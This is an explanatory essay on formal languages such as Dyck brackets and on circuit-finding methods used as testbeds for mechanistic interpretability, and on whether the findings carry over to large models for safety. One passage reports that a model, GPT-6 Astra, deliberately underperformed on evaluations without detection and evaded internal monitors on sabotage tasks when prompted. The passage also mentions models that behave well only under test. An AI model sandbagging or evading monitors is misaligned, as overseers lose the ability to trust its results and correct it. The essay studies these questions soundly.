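# Formal languages as a testbed for interpretability, and what this contributes to AI safety

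## Formal languages, transformers and circuits

A formal language is a set of strings defined by exact rules. A standard example is the set of correctly balanced brackets, which includes `([])` but not `([)]`. Linguists and computer scientists have studied such sets since the 1950s. More recently, machine-learning researchers have used them as a testbed, a small controlled setting for studying neural networks. They train a small transformer, the type of network behind today's large language models, on strings from a formal language, then examine the network's internals to find out how it follows the rules.

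Work of this kind belongs to mechanistic interpretability. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, compare it to reverse-engineering a compiled binary into readable source code. They attribute the growing concern about the safety and reliability of language models mainly to how little anyone understands about how the models work. An artificial language makes the reverse engineering easier in one respect, because the researcher wrote the rules and can list what a model must keep track of to predict the next symbol correctly, which nobody can do for English.

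### Grammars and the Chomsky hierarchy

In formal language theory, an alphabet is a finite set of symbols, a string is a finite sequence of them, and a language is any set of strings over the alphabet. Most languages of interest contain infinitely many strings, so we cannot list them all. Instead, we use a grammar, which is a finite set of rules that generates every string in the language and no others. None of these definitions involve meaning. Fitch and Friederici (2012) point out in *Artificial grammar learning meets formal language theory* that one can easily design a grammar that accepts "cat" and rejects "katze", but that the grammar would have nothing to do with cats.

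In the 1950s the linguist Noam Chomsky arranged grammars in levels according to the kind of abstract machine that can recognise their strings. Each level contains the one below it.

Regular languages, the lowest level of the Chomsky hierarchy, are those that a finite-state automaton can recognise. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them as it reads each symbol. PARITY, the set of bit strings with an odd number of 1s, is regular because an automaton needs only two states to recognise it ("odd so far" and "even so far"), however long the string.

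The next class, the context-free languages, includes the set of strings with some number of opening brackets followed by the same number of closing ones, such as `((()))`. A finite-state automaton can't recognise this language because it would need a separate state for every possible count. A pushdown automaton can, because it adds a stack, a memory in which only the most recently stored item is accessible. These languages are called "context-free" because each rule of their grammars rewrites a single symbol regardless of its neighbours.

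Context-sensitive grammars can generate some languages that context-free grammars cannot. One example is the copy language, which contains every string that consists of some sequence written twice, such as `123123`. A single stack is not enough to recognize this language, because a stack returns its items in reverse order and copying requires them in the original order. According to *Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025), only a few phenomena in human language, including certain crossing dependencies in Swiss German, require a context-sensitive grammar rather than a context-free one.

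Hu and colleagues note that transformers can learn some context-free languages but fail on some regular ones. The Chomsky hierarchy therefore doesn't rank languages by how hard they are for transformers, so theorists now also classify languages with logics that describe what a transformer can compute.

### Brackets, one token at a time

The Dyck languages are the languages of correctly nested brackets, and Dyck-k is the one with k types of bracket. A short context-free grammar generates Dyck-2, where ε stands for the empty string:

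```
S → ( S ) S
S → [ S ] S
S → ε
```

To recognise a Dyck string, a reader pushes each opening bracket onto a stack and removes the top one when the matching closing bracket arrives. A closing bracket that does not match the top of the stack makes the string invalid. The depth is the number of brackets still open, that is, the opening brackets read so far minus the closing ones. Here is the procedure on `([])(`, a token being one unit of input, in this case a single bracket:

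| Token read | Stack afterwards (top at right) | Depth | Tokens allowed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| `[` | `( [` | 2 | `(` `[` `]` |
| `]` | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |
| `)` | empty | 0 | `(` `[` end |
| `(` | `(` | 1 | `(` `[` `)` |

The string `([])(` is a prefix, and one more `)` would complete it as a Dyck-2 string. The last column shows what a model needs to compute. Depth determines whether the string may end and whether a closing bracket may come next, but not which one. For example, the depth is 1 after both `(` and `[`, but the permitted closing brackets differ. A counter is therefore enough for Dyck-1, while Dyck-2 also requires the type of the bracket on top of the stack.

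Researchers favour Dyck languages partly because of a theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger. As Strobl, Merrill and colleagues (2023) state it in *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?*, one can obtain any context-free language from a Dyck language by intersecting it with a regular language and then replacing symbols according to a fixed scheme. In that sense, all context-free structure is built from nested brackets. But the theorem is about sets of strings, so it does not imply that a network that handles brackets will handle every other context-free language.

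Two variants of the Dyck languages come up often. Hewitt, Hahn and colleagues (2020), in *RNNs can generate bounded hierarchical languages with optimal memory*, introduced Dyck-(k,m), which caps the depth at m because human languages rarely nest one clause inside the middle of another more than three deep. The cap makes the language regular. For example, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of 3, there are only 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 possible stacks, so a finite-state automaton with one state per stack can recognise the language. The second variant, Shuffle-Dyck, relaxes the nesting. Each bracket type must balance on its own, but different types may cross, so `([)]` is a member. With two or more types, Shuffle-Dyck is no longer context-free, but a machine with one counter per type can recognise it, so more types or a higher level in the Chomsky hierarchy do not always require more elaborate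 memory.

### A grammar with probabilities

A plain grammar settles which strings are legal. To produce training data one also has to decide how often each occurs, and a probabilistic context-free grammar (PCFG) does this by attaching a probability to every rule. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained models on three PCFGs, one of them a simple fragment of English. A cut-down version of that fragment, with illustrative probabilities, looks like this:

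```
Sentence    → NounPhrase VerbPhrase     1.0
NounPhrase  → Noun                      0.6
NounPhrase  → Adjective Noun            0.4
VerbPhrase  → Verb                      0.5
VerbPhrase  → Verb NounPhrase           0.5
```

One derivation starts with Sentence and rewrites it as NounPhrase VerbPhrase. The noun phrase then becomes Adjective Noun (probability 0.4), the verb phrase becomes Verb NounPhrase (0.5), and the new noun phrase becomes Noun (0.6). This gives Adjective Noun Verb Noun with probability 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.12. Choosing words at random then produces a sentence such as "hungry dogs chase cats". The full fragment also has a rule that joins two noun phrases with a conjunction into a larger one. Because this rule can apply to its own output, phrases can nest without limit.

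Such a grammar determines the correct prediction at every point. After "hungry dogs chase", the probability is 0.5 that the sentence ends, 0.3 that a noun comes next, and 0.2 that an adjective does. Researchers can compare a model's predictions directly with these probabilities.

### The parts of a transformer

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and outputs, for each token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Training adjusts the model's weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Special tokens mark the beginning and end of a string. After `([`, a model that has learned Dyck-2 should give almost no probability to `)` or to the end marker.

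The function that produces a model's probabilities never outputs exactly zero, so even invalid strings get some probability. Hewitt and colleagues therefore use a threshold. A model generates a language if, for some ε > 0, the language contains exactly the strings in which every token gets a probability of at least ε. Experimenters usually apply a looser test and count how many of the model's outputs are valid. Menon and colleagues trained transformers that had only two layers with four attention heads, and more than 99% of the strings sampled from them were valid.

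Inside the network, an embedding first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and usually some information about the token's position goes in as well. Each position in the sequence then carries its own vector through the layers. A layer does not replace this vector. It adds to it:

```
new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output
```

The running total at each position is the residual stream. Layers pass information to later layers only through it. After the last layer, a matrix turns the vector at each position into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

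Attention heads move information between positions. At each position a head computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector from the residual stream. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at this and all earlier positions, and softmax converts the comparisons into weights that add up to 1:

```
weight on position j = softmax over j of (query · key_j / √d)
```

Here d is the number of entries in each key vector. The head uses these weights to average the values, then multiplies the result by one more matrix. The weights for every pair of positions form the head's attention pattern, which researchers often draw as a grid.

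An MLP (multi-layer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) applies a linear map, a simple non-linear function and another linear map to each position separately. It can therefore transform the information that attention heads have gathered at a position, but it cannot bring in information from other positions.

Brackets show how the parts could combine. Suppose a head attends equally to all the brackets so far, with a value of +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. Its output is the depth divided by the length, which is 1/5 after `([])(` and 0 after `([])`. An MLP can then test whether the output is above zero. In principle, this method is complete for Dyck-1, but at depth 1 the signal shrinks as the string grows, and after a thousand tokens the MLP has to distinguish roughly 0.001 from 0.

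Dyck-2 also requires finding the latest opening bracket whose depth equals the current depth. After `([]`, that bracket is `(`, because the more recent `[` is already closed. A head in a second layer could find it if the first layer has written the depth into the residual stream.

### Circuits, and how to test for them

That two-step method is an example of a possible circuit. A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out one identifiable computation. Rai and colleagues describe the network as a graph whose nodes are components such as heads and MLPs and whose edges are the paths between them. The circuit is the subgraph responsible for a given behaviour. Drawing such a graph for brackets is easy, but showing that a trained model contains it is harder, and the available tools differ a good deal in what they can establish.

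A probe is a small classifier, often linear, trained to predict some property from a model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it runs. For brackets, a researcher might record the residual stream at every position in many strings and train a probe to predict the depth. High accuracy would show that the activations carry information about depth, but not that the model uses it. If a head averages over the earlier tokens for any purpose, its output contains information about the bracket counts, and a probe may recover the depth from it even if no later layer does. Rai and colleagues therefore class probe results as correlational.

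A causal intervention changes an internal value and checks whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. Suppose a researcher claims that one head carries the depth to the model's final prediction. To test this, the researcher runs the model on `(())`, where the depth is 0 and the string may end, and on `(()(`, where the depth is 2 and the string must continue. The researcher then runs the model on `(())` again, but replaces that head's output at the last position with its output from the `(()(` run. If the claim is right, the probability of the end marker should fall and the probability of `)` should rise. If nothing changes, either the head does not carry the depth to the prediction or another part of the network can do the same job.

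The substitution can go in either direction. Damaging one component in an otherwise normal run tests whether the behaviour needs it, while restoring one component in an otherwise damaged run tests how far it suffices to bring the behaviour back. The replacement value also matters. Setting a head's output to zero is simple, but the rest of the network may never have received that value in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Using a value from a run on another valid prefix, as in the example, largely avoids this problem.

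Both methods assume that the researcher already has a property or a component in mind. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for when there is no such guess. It addresses a difficulty that researchers call superposition: a network can represent more properties than it has dimensions, so that a single unit responds to several unrelated things. An SAE is a second network that learns to rewrite an activation vector h as a usually longer list of numbers, the latents, most of which are zero for any given input, and then to rebuild h from that list:

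```
latents  = g(W_enc · h + b_enc)
rebuilt  = W_dec · latents + b_dec
loss     = |h − rebuilt|² + λ · (sum of the sizes of the latents)
```

In the usual design, g sets negative numbers to zero, and λ controls how heavily the loss penalises active latents. Researchers hope that each latent will represent one property that a person can name. For example, Menon and colleagues labelled one latent in a bracket model "depth of 11 or more". Such a label again describes a correlation. Testing it requires clamping the latent, which means fixing it at a chosen value, rebuilding the activation and running the rest of the model. Some well-labelled latents fail this test.

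### What is known, and what is not

A formal language gives interpretability research only a partial answer key, because there are two answers one might know.

In a testbed, the researcher always knows the rule that generated the data, but training does not reveal the algorithm that the model runs. Many algorithms obey the same rule. For example, one can check a Dyck-1 string by keeping a running count or by deleting adjacent pairs `()` until nothing is left, and both methods give the same verdicts. A model might also have learned something that works only up to the length and depth of its training strings, and no test within that range would expose this. Menon and colleagues looked for latents that track depth because depth is the natural variable for the task, and they acknowledge that each of their languages may have other, equivalent formulations. For their grammar of arithmetic expressions,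 they infer that the model keeps a counter because doing without one would be far more convoluted. This argument is reasonable, but it depends on what seems simple to a person.

We know for certain which algorithm a transformer uses only when someone has built it in. Theorists have set a transformer's weights by hand so that it handles Dyck-k, and Strobl and colleagues list one such construction, by Yao and colleagues (2021). Programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer, can also be compiled into working networks, and a RASP program for Dyck-k exists for every k. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) mentions this program but says it is unclear whether trained transformers learn anything similar.

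A failed experiment is more informative on a compiled model than on a trained one. Suppose an interpretability method finds no sign of nesting depth in a model trained on a Dyck language. Either the method missed it or the model does not use it, and knowing the grammar is not enough to tell which. In a compiled model whose program computes depth, the same result is clear evidence against the method. However, a compiled model's weights come from a program that someone wrote and may look nothing like those that training produces, so a method that succeeds on a compiled model must still be tested on a trained one.

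## The argument from small models to safer large ones

Models that match brackets pose no danger themselves, so the safety case for studying them depends on what they can teach researchers about large language models. That case has four premises:

1. Watching a model's behaviour cannot settle some safety questions.
2. The algorithms inside large language models are mostly unknown.
3. Formal languages make a model's algorithm easier to find, because the researcher knows the rule, can generate unlimited data and can retrain the model cheaply.
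4. What researchers find in this way carries over to large models.

Even if all four hold, someone still has to use the knowledge to detect or prevent harmful behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that few interpretability tools have been used for this.

### Why behaviour is not enough

Suppose two models have learned Dyck-1. Model A counts the open brackets exactly, while Model B's count cannot rise above 10. The two models make identical predictions on every string whose depth stays at 10 or less. After eleven opening brackets followed by ten closing ones, Model A's count is 1, so it correctly predicts that the string cannot end yet. Model B's count stopped at 10 and then fell to 0, so it allows the string to end with one bracket still open.

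A tester who never goes past depth 10 can't tell the models apart. Going to depth 100 would expose model B, but not a model whose count sticks at 100. Any finite set of test strings has a greatest depth, and a model whose count sticks at that depth would pass. Sharkey and colleagues make the same point about AI systems in general. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, Naseem (2026) likewise argues that current alignment methods, which treat the model as a black box, offer limited guarantees about new situations or adversarial inputs.

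Random testing is also bad at finding rare triggers. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens. If a model misbehaves only after one particular sequence, a billion random tests have roughly a 3 in 10¹⁵ chance of including it. A model that can distinguish tests from real use is even harder to catch, since it could behave well in every test.

A researcher who located model B's counter and saw it stop at 10 could predict the failure at depth 11 and confirm it with a single string. This would be useful, but it would not guarantee how the model behaves on all inputs. Researchers run causal interventions on a finite set of inputs too, and an explanation that fits all of them may still be wrong on others.

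Developers of large models can also look for evidence in the chain of thought, the text a model writes while working towards an answer. A monitor, usually a second model, can read it for signs of trouble. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it got past OpenAI's internal monitors on some sabotage tasks.

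These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. The company's other evaluations suggest that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol, and OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden inside unrelated text. The results therefore show that a chain of thought can fail as evidence, but they don't show that Astra conceals anything in ordinary use.

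Astra also uses looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that this alarmed them. They worried less about Astra itself than that other companies might extend the technique until a model's reasoning steps became completely opaque.

OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques that go beyond the chain of thought, but it does not name interpretability. Premise 1 is sound, but besides interpretability it supports every other kind of check that doesn't rely on a model's outputs, including limits on what the model can access.

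### How much is unknown

People design the training process of a large model, but the training itself produces the algorithms. As Sharkey and colleagues point out, a developer can therefore build a capable system without understanding how it works. Their review has authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Apollo Research and several universities, so the group raising this concern includes people with access to the models. *Position* (2025), which calls for an algorithmic understanding of generative AI, also treats the question of which algorithms language models use as fundamental and still open.

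How language models work is mostly, but not entirely, unknown. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* reports progress in understanding how models retrieve relevant words from earlier in a sentence, identify the grammatical function of certain words and do simple arithmetic. Nobody has assembled these pieces into an account of a whole model.

An algorithm may be unknown because researchers have not found it yet, or because there is nothing as compact as an algorithm to find. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe the field's goal as a complete specification of a network's computation, perhaps as explicit as pseudocode. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that the computations of real models reduce to clean code. If they are right, researchers who spend years on bracket models could come to expect short programs where there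 are none.

It is also unclear whether the field's methods are good enough to decide the matter. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) lists critiques of the field's tractability, the soundness of its methods and the significance of its results. Premise 2 is therefore easy to accept as a description of the present, but the lack of results that makes the research seem necessary is also some evidence that it may not succeed.

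### What a known rule makes easier

Knowing the rule helps a researcher decide which quantities to look for and make clean comparisons. The prefixes `(` and `[` differ only in bracket type, so swapping activations between the model's runs on them isolates the effect of bracket type. It is much harder to construct pairs of English sentences that differ in exactly one respect.

Unlimited data let the researcher decide what the model never sees in training. There are 6,564,120,420 balanced strings with 20 pairs of brackets of one type, and about 7 × 10¹⁵ with two types. A researcher can leave out every string deeper than 10, train the model, and test it at depth 11 to find out whether training produced model A or model B. For a large language model, it is often hard to tell whether the training data contained anything like a given test sentence.

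Small models can be retrained many times, so researchers can test whether what they observe in one model holds in others. If one model keeps a counter, they can train fifty more from different random starting weights and see how many do the same. They can also change the grammar slightly, or remove a layer, and see how the circuit changes. Frontier models are too expensive to retrain fifty times for such a question.

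None of this reveals the algorithm directly. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, came across a good example when he trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. The task is to add two numbers, a and b, and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. The rule could hardly be simpler, but the model turned the numbers into angles and combined them with a trigonometric identity:

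```
cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) · cos(wb) − sin(wa) · sin(wb)
where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k
```

Angles wrap around a circle just as remainders wrap around at p, so the method gives the right answer. Nanda had not expected the model to use it. He couldn't work out what the model was doing just from knowing the rule, but knowing it helped him test his explanation once he had one.

Premise 3 is the least controversial of the four. The dispute is over whether the features that make these models easy to study also make them unrepresentative.

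### Three things that might carry over

Premise 4 combines three claims that need different evidence. A circuit found in a small model might also exist in large ones (transfer of mechanisms). An interpretability method might succeed or fail in large models as it did in the testbed (transfer of lessons about methods). A general result about what transformers can compute, or how they represent information, might apply to models of any size (transfer of theory).

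| What transfers | Example | What would confirm it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanisms | A large model matches brackets in computer code with the circuit found in a small Dyck-2 model | Interventions on the corresponding parts of several large models change the closing bracket as predicted | The large models match brackets correctly, but the interventions show that they use another computation |
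| Lessons about methods | A method that misses a variable in a testbed also misses one in a large model | Methods rank in a similar order in testbeds and in large models where researchers have planted something to find | The two rankings have nothing to do with each other |
| Theory | A limit proved for transformers with a fixed number of layers applies to a deployed model | The model's errors appear on the tasks, and at the lengths, where the theory predicts them | The model violates an assumption of the proof, or the limit matters only at lengths that never occur |

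The most ambitious claim is that mechanisms found in small models transfer to larger ones. Nanda's main reason for studying toy language models is that they may contain circuits that recur in larger models. His example is the induction head, part of a two-head circuit that continues repeated sequences. If "A B" has occurred earlier in a text and "A" appears again, the circuit predicts "B". Nanda and his colleagues first found it in two-layer models without MLPs, and later in every larger model they examined. It is not yet clear whether circuits typically recur in this way. Bereska and Gavves treat universality, the idea that different networks converge on the same circuits, as a hypothesis, and Sharkey and colleagues still list it among the open problems.

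The induction head is also weaker support for formal languages than it may seem. A toy language model is a small transformer trained on ordinary text, so it differs from a large language model mainly in size, whereas a model trained on brackets also differs in its data. Nanda is less enthusiastic about models trained on algorithmic tasks than about toy language models. He guessed that the trigonometry a model used for modular addition would not turn up elsewhere, although some of the broader insights might.

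He has also proposed a direct way to check. Researchers have worked out how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "Anna and Tom went out, and Tom gave a book to". One could train a tiny transformer on a stripped-down version of this task, with little more than the names, and see whether it learns the same algorithm. The result would depend partly on what counts as the same algorithm. Two models might carry out the same steps with differently arranged attention heads, and a search for the original circuit may then miss the shared algorithm.

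Lessons about methods don't require the small model to resemble a large one in detail, provided it poses the same difficulty for the method. Failures are more informative than successes, especially on compiled models. If a method misses a variable in a compiled model, its failure to find one in a large model is little evidence that the variable is absent. Nanda was less sure of this benefit than of recurring circuits, because some techniques that work well in toy models had worked less well in larger ones. Sharkey and colleagues similarly want researchers to test methods on networks with a known answer, but warn against relying on small toy models for this.

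Even a method's failure on a small model can mislead researchers about large ones. Sparse autoencoders are meant for networks that represent many properties, with only a few active at once. A bracket model may track only two or three quantities, and most of them matter at every token. A sparse autoencoder that does badly there might still do well on a model trained on internet text. Researchers need to know why the method failed before drawing conclusions about large models.

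If a theorem covers every transformer of a certain kind, it holds for large models of that kind regardless of what small models do. The uncertainty is whether a given large model meets the theorem's assumptions, which might include a fixed number of layers, limited numerical precision or no chain of thought. A change of architecture can break an assumption. For example, a theorem about fixed depth still applies to a looped transformer that repeats its layers a fixed number of times, but not to one that repeats them more often for longer inputs.

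Other theories start as explanations of what happened in a small experiment. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model of superposition in which a network compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

```
h    = W · x
x'   = ReLU(Wᵀ · h + b)
loss = sum over inputs and features of aᵢ (xᵢ − x'ᵢ)²
```

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and aᵢ is the importance of feature i. One version has five features but only two numbers in h, so the network cannot keep all the features separate. As the features became sparser (absent from more of the inputs), the network represented more of them in the same two dimensions. Sharing dimensions does the most harm when several features are present together, which happens less often when features are sparse. If each feature is present in a tenth of the inputs, independently of the others, a given pair appears together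 in only one input in a hundred. ReLU can filter out much of the remaining interference.

This model contains no language, but it offers an explanation of why single neurons in language models respond to unrelated things. It also yields the testable prediction that sparse properties are the ones that share space. Bereska and Gavves note that much of the research on superposition uses simplified models, and stress the need to study it in practical transformers as well.

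### Objections and replies

Stephen Casper, one of Nanda's co-authors on the 2025 review, made the best-known criticism of toy problems in his blog series "Engineer's Interpretability Sequence", which he discussed with Filan (2023). Casper complains that researchers rarely explain why they chose a particular toy task, which leaves them free to pick whichever one gives a neat result. He also thinks these tasks remove the hardest part of the work, which is coming up with a hypothesis about the mechanism. A person can guess how a model might solve a toy task because a simple program solves it. We use neural networks for problems where we can't write such a program, and Casper expects that dangerous failures in advanced systems will not have simple mechanisms either.

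Sharkey and colleagues call a related problem "streetlight interpretability", after the joke about the man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because he can see there. Formal languages are clearly open to this criticism because they are so simple that the grammar of Dyck-2, for example, takes three lines.

One reply is that simple rules do not always lead to obvious mechanisms, as was the case with modular addition. Another is that solving toy problems has often led scientists to theories that worked on harder ones. Casper objects to how much of the field's effort goes to exploratory work, not to the work itself. He wants researchers to judge tools by whether the tools can predict a model's behaviour on new inputs, guide changes to the model, or replace it with a simpler program. He also challenged other researchers to recover the undisclosed rule behind a network's training labels.

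The same design would suit formal languages. One team could choose a grammar and train a model on it, and a second team would have to work out the algorithm from the model alone. The second team would not know the answer in advance, but the first team could still check the result. Without a test like this, a solved bracket model is poor evidence that anyone could reverse-engineer a large model. Casper's criticism applies much less to the negative results, because a method that fails even on an easy task is unlikely to work on a harder one.

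A second objection is that large models may run on many overlapping heuristics instead of one clean algorithm. Quanta Magazine reports several findings that suggest this. Models sometimes use different procedures for variations of the same task, for no apparent reason. Some contain many independent groups of components that do the same thing. When researchers switched off one part of a model, other parts sometimes changed their behaviour and took over its function. A language model closing brackets in code might similarly combine a rough count with the indentation and with memorised patterns of how such lines usually end.

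Defenders can answer that a collection of heuristics is still a mechanism, and that testbeds can include such heuristics. For example, a researcher could write a grammar in which a superficial cue predicts the right bracket 95% of the time, train a model that uses both the cue and the rule, and see which interpretability methods detect both. This is a good defense of using testbeds to evaluate methods, but it doesn't show that the clean circuit from a small model will also be found in a large one, where it might be one contributor among several, or absent.

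According to Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda has moved from hoping to reverse-engineer models completely to seeing interpretability as one useful tool among many. Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) doubt the whole approach. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, they contrast Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritise such work with a call for more of it by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic.

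The remaining objection is that scale itself may change the mechanism, and even the direction of the change is hard to predict. A small model's limited capacity may force it to learn a compact rule where a large one could memorise cases or keep several methods side by side. But a small model may also have too few layers for the general algorithm and learn a shortcut that a larger model would not need. In either case, the circuit found in the small model would result from its size.

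Formal languages at least make this testable. A researcher can train models of two, four, eight and sixteen layers on the same grammar and look for the same circuit in each. If the circuit is gone by the eight-layer model, there is little reason to expect it in a frontier model. If it survives, size is less likely to be an obstacle, but the difference in data remains. A model trained only on brackets can use its whole network for them, while in a language model bracket matching has to share the network with everything else the model has learned.

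## Proofs about the algorithms a transformer can use

Training a bracket model at several sizes shows whether a circuit persists at those sizes, but not at others. Theorists instead prove what every transformer of a given kind can or cannot compute. Their results rule out some explanations of a trained model in advance, but also show that many explanations can fit the same behaviour.

### Upper and lower bounds

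An upper bound is a class of languages that includes every language a transformer can recognise, and perhaps others. A lower bound is a class containing only languages that a transformer can recognise, though perhaps not all of them.

The upper bound is a logic called FO(M), first-order logic with majority. A sentence in this logic states that some position, every position, or at least half of all positions in a string has a given property:

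```
∃i. a(i) ∧ b(i+1)     somewhere an a comes directly before a b
Mi. b(i)              at least half of the symbols are b
```

The majority quantifier M corresponds to a head that attends equally to every token and so computes the fraction that have the property. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) notes that without M, the logic is too weak to describe ordinary softmax attention.

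In *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) prove that for every log-precision transformer that classifies strings, there is an FO(M) sentence that is true of exactly the strings the transformer accepts. In a log-precision transformer, the number of bits per number may grow with the logarithm of the input's length. With a fixed number of bits, 1/n rounds to zero when the input length n is large enough, and an attention head can then no longer attend equally to every token. Merrill and Sabharwal put this point at about 10⁸ tokens for float16 and 10⁴² for bfloat16, although an 8-bit format would reach it at about 2,000.

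The theorem shows that a transformer can be translated into a sentence in FO(M), but it does not show the reverse, and Merrill and Sabharwal believe that FO(M) contains many sentences that no transformer can compute. They speculate that researchers could translate trained models into the logic to read them, since each part of a sentence states a condition on the input. But the theorem guarantees only that a sentence exists, and for a model with billions of weights, that sentence might be as hard to read as the weights. The proof also does not cover models that reason in a chain of thought, because it fails when a model reads back the tokens it has generated.

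The lower bound comes from RASP, the programming language for transformers. In *Counting Like Transformers*, Yang and Chiang (2024) point out that RASP relies on operations that ordinary transformers may not be able to perform, such as giving a token exactly zero attention, so they define a more restricted version, C-RASP. Each line of a C-RASP program assigns a count or a true/false value to every position in the string. A line may check which symbol is at the position, count how many positions so far have some property, add, subtract or compare counts, or combine true/false values. They prove that every C-RASP program compiles exactly into a transformer with softmax attention that works on strings of any length.

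### Counting brackets

Their program for Dyck-1 has seven lines, here with more readable names:

```
opened(i)      = number of ( up to position i
closed(i)      = number of ) up to position i
violation(i)   = closed(i) > opened(i)
violations(i)  = number of positions up to i with a violation
matched(i)     = violations(i) is 0
balanced(i)    = opened(i) equals closed(i)
accept(i)      = matched(i) and balanced(i)
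```

The program accepts a string if the last line is true at the last position. Here it runs on `())(`:

| Position | Token | Opened | Closed | Depth | Violations | Matched | Balanced | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 2 | `)` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | `)` | 1 | 2 | −1 | 1 | no | no | no |
| 4 | `(` | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | no | yes | no |

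The string ends at depth 0, so a program that checked only the final depth would accept it. This program rejects it because the depth fell to −1 at position 3, and the count of violations never goes back down. A model needs this check to judge arbitrary strings, but not to predict the next bracket in valid ones.

In the compiled transformer, heads that attend equally to all tokens do the counting. Attention produces averages, so with a start token in front of the string, the model stores both `opened` and `closed` at position 4 as 2/5. The MLP can still compare them because both have the same divisor. A head in a later layer then counts the violations. The model needs no information about position.

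### Why two bracket types are harder

No C-RASP program recognises Dyck-2, because a fixed number of counts cannot carry enough information. Suppose a program keeps ten counts and the first half of a string has 1,000 brackets. Each count is then between 0 and 1,000, which fits in 10 bits. The values the program computes in the second half depend on the first half only through these counts, so the program can use at most 100 bits of information about the first half there.

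Now suppose the first half consists of 1,000 opening brackets, each round or square. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ such sequences, and each requires a different sequence of closing brackets, so checking the second half takes 1,000 bits of information about the first. Adding more counts only makes the failure occur at longer lengths, because k counts carry about k · log₂(n) bits across the midpoint, while n opening brackets require n bits. Hu and colleagues give this proof, using a general bound from *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024).

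FO(M) can define Dyck-k for every k, because its conditions can relate two positions, such as an opening bracket and the bracket that closes it. In C-RASP, each condition refers to only one position. C-RASP can still define Shuffle-Dyck, since each bracket type needs only its own counts. Hu and colleagues used this distinction to choose training languages.

Transformers may still be able to recognise a language that falls outside a lower bound, and theorists have built transformers by hand that handle Dyck-k. However, Yang and Chiang also prove that a transformer with fixed-precision numbers is no more powerful than C-RASP. So no such transformer, at least without position encodings, recognises Dyck-2 at every length and depth. Strings long and deep enough to expose this limit may never occur in practice.

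Capping the depth removes the obstacle because it limits the number of possible stacks. With two bracket types and a maximum depth of 4, only 31 stacks are possible, so five bits are enough to pass the stack from the first half of a string to the second, whatever the string's length.

### Which algorithms extend to longer strings

A transformer may be able to run a correct algorithm and still learn another one that fits the training strings but fails on longer ones. Researchers had conjectured that transformers generalise to longer strings on exactly those tasks that short programs in a restricted form of RASP can solve. Huang and colleagues turned this conjecture into a theorem about an idealised form of training.

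For each length n, the procedure considers every transformer that reproduces the target perfectly on strings of up to n/2 symbols, and picks the simplest or one very close to it. The simplicity measure covers the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights. It also penalises attention to distant positions when that attention depends only on position. If a C-RASP program exists for the task, the chosen transformer is also correct on all strings of up to n symbols once n is large enough.

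The proof works by elimination. Preferring simple transformers leaves only finitely many candidate algorithms. Each wrong candidate makes its first mistake at some input length, and training rules it out on reaching that length, so eventually only correct algorithms are left.

The theorem covers Dyck-1 and an extended C-RASP whose programs may refer to nearby positions or periodic ones, such as every second position. Even the extended version has no program for PARITY or for the language over the symbols a, b and e in which the last symbol other than e must be b. A two-state automaton recognises this second language, but counting the a's and b's does not determine which came last, and any number of e's may follow that symbol.

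Huang and colleagues then trained ordinary transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and tested them on strings of up to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, and marked a string as correct only if the model got every step right. They found C-RASP programs for 13 of the regular languages and proved that none exists for the other four. The models generalised to longer strings in the 13 languages that have programs, but failed to do so in the other four. Standard measures of a language's complexity were much worse at predicting the results.

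The match between theory and experiment is impressive, with some qualifications. The experimenters chose training settings that worked well on strings of up to 100 symbols, so only strings of 101 to 150 symbols are a held-out test. The theorem assumes a perfect fit to the training data and gives no figure for how large n must be. It also covers only transformers with learned absolute positions or no position encoding, whereas many current language models use rotary encodings.

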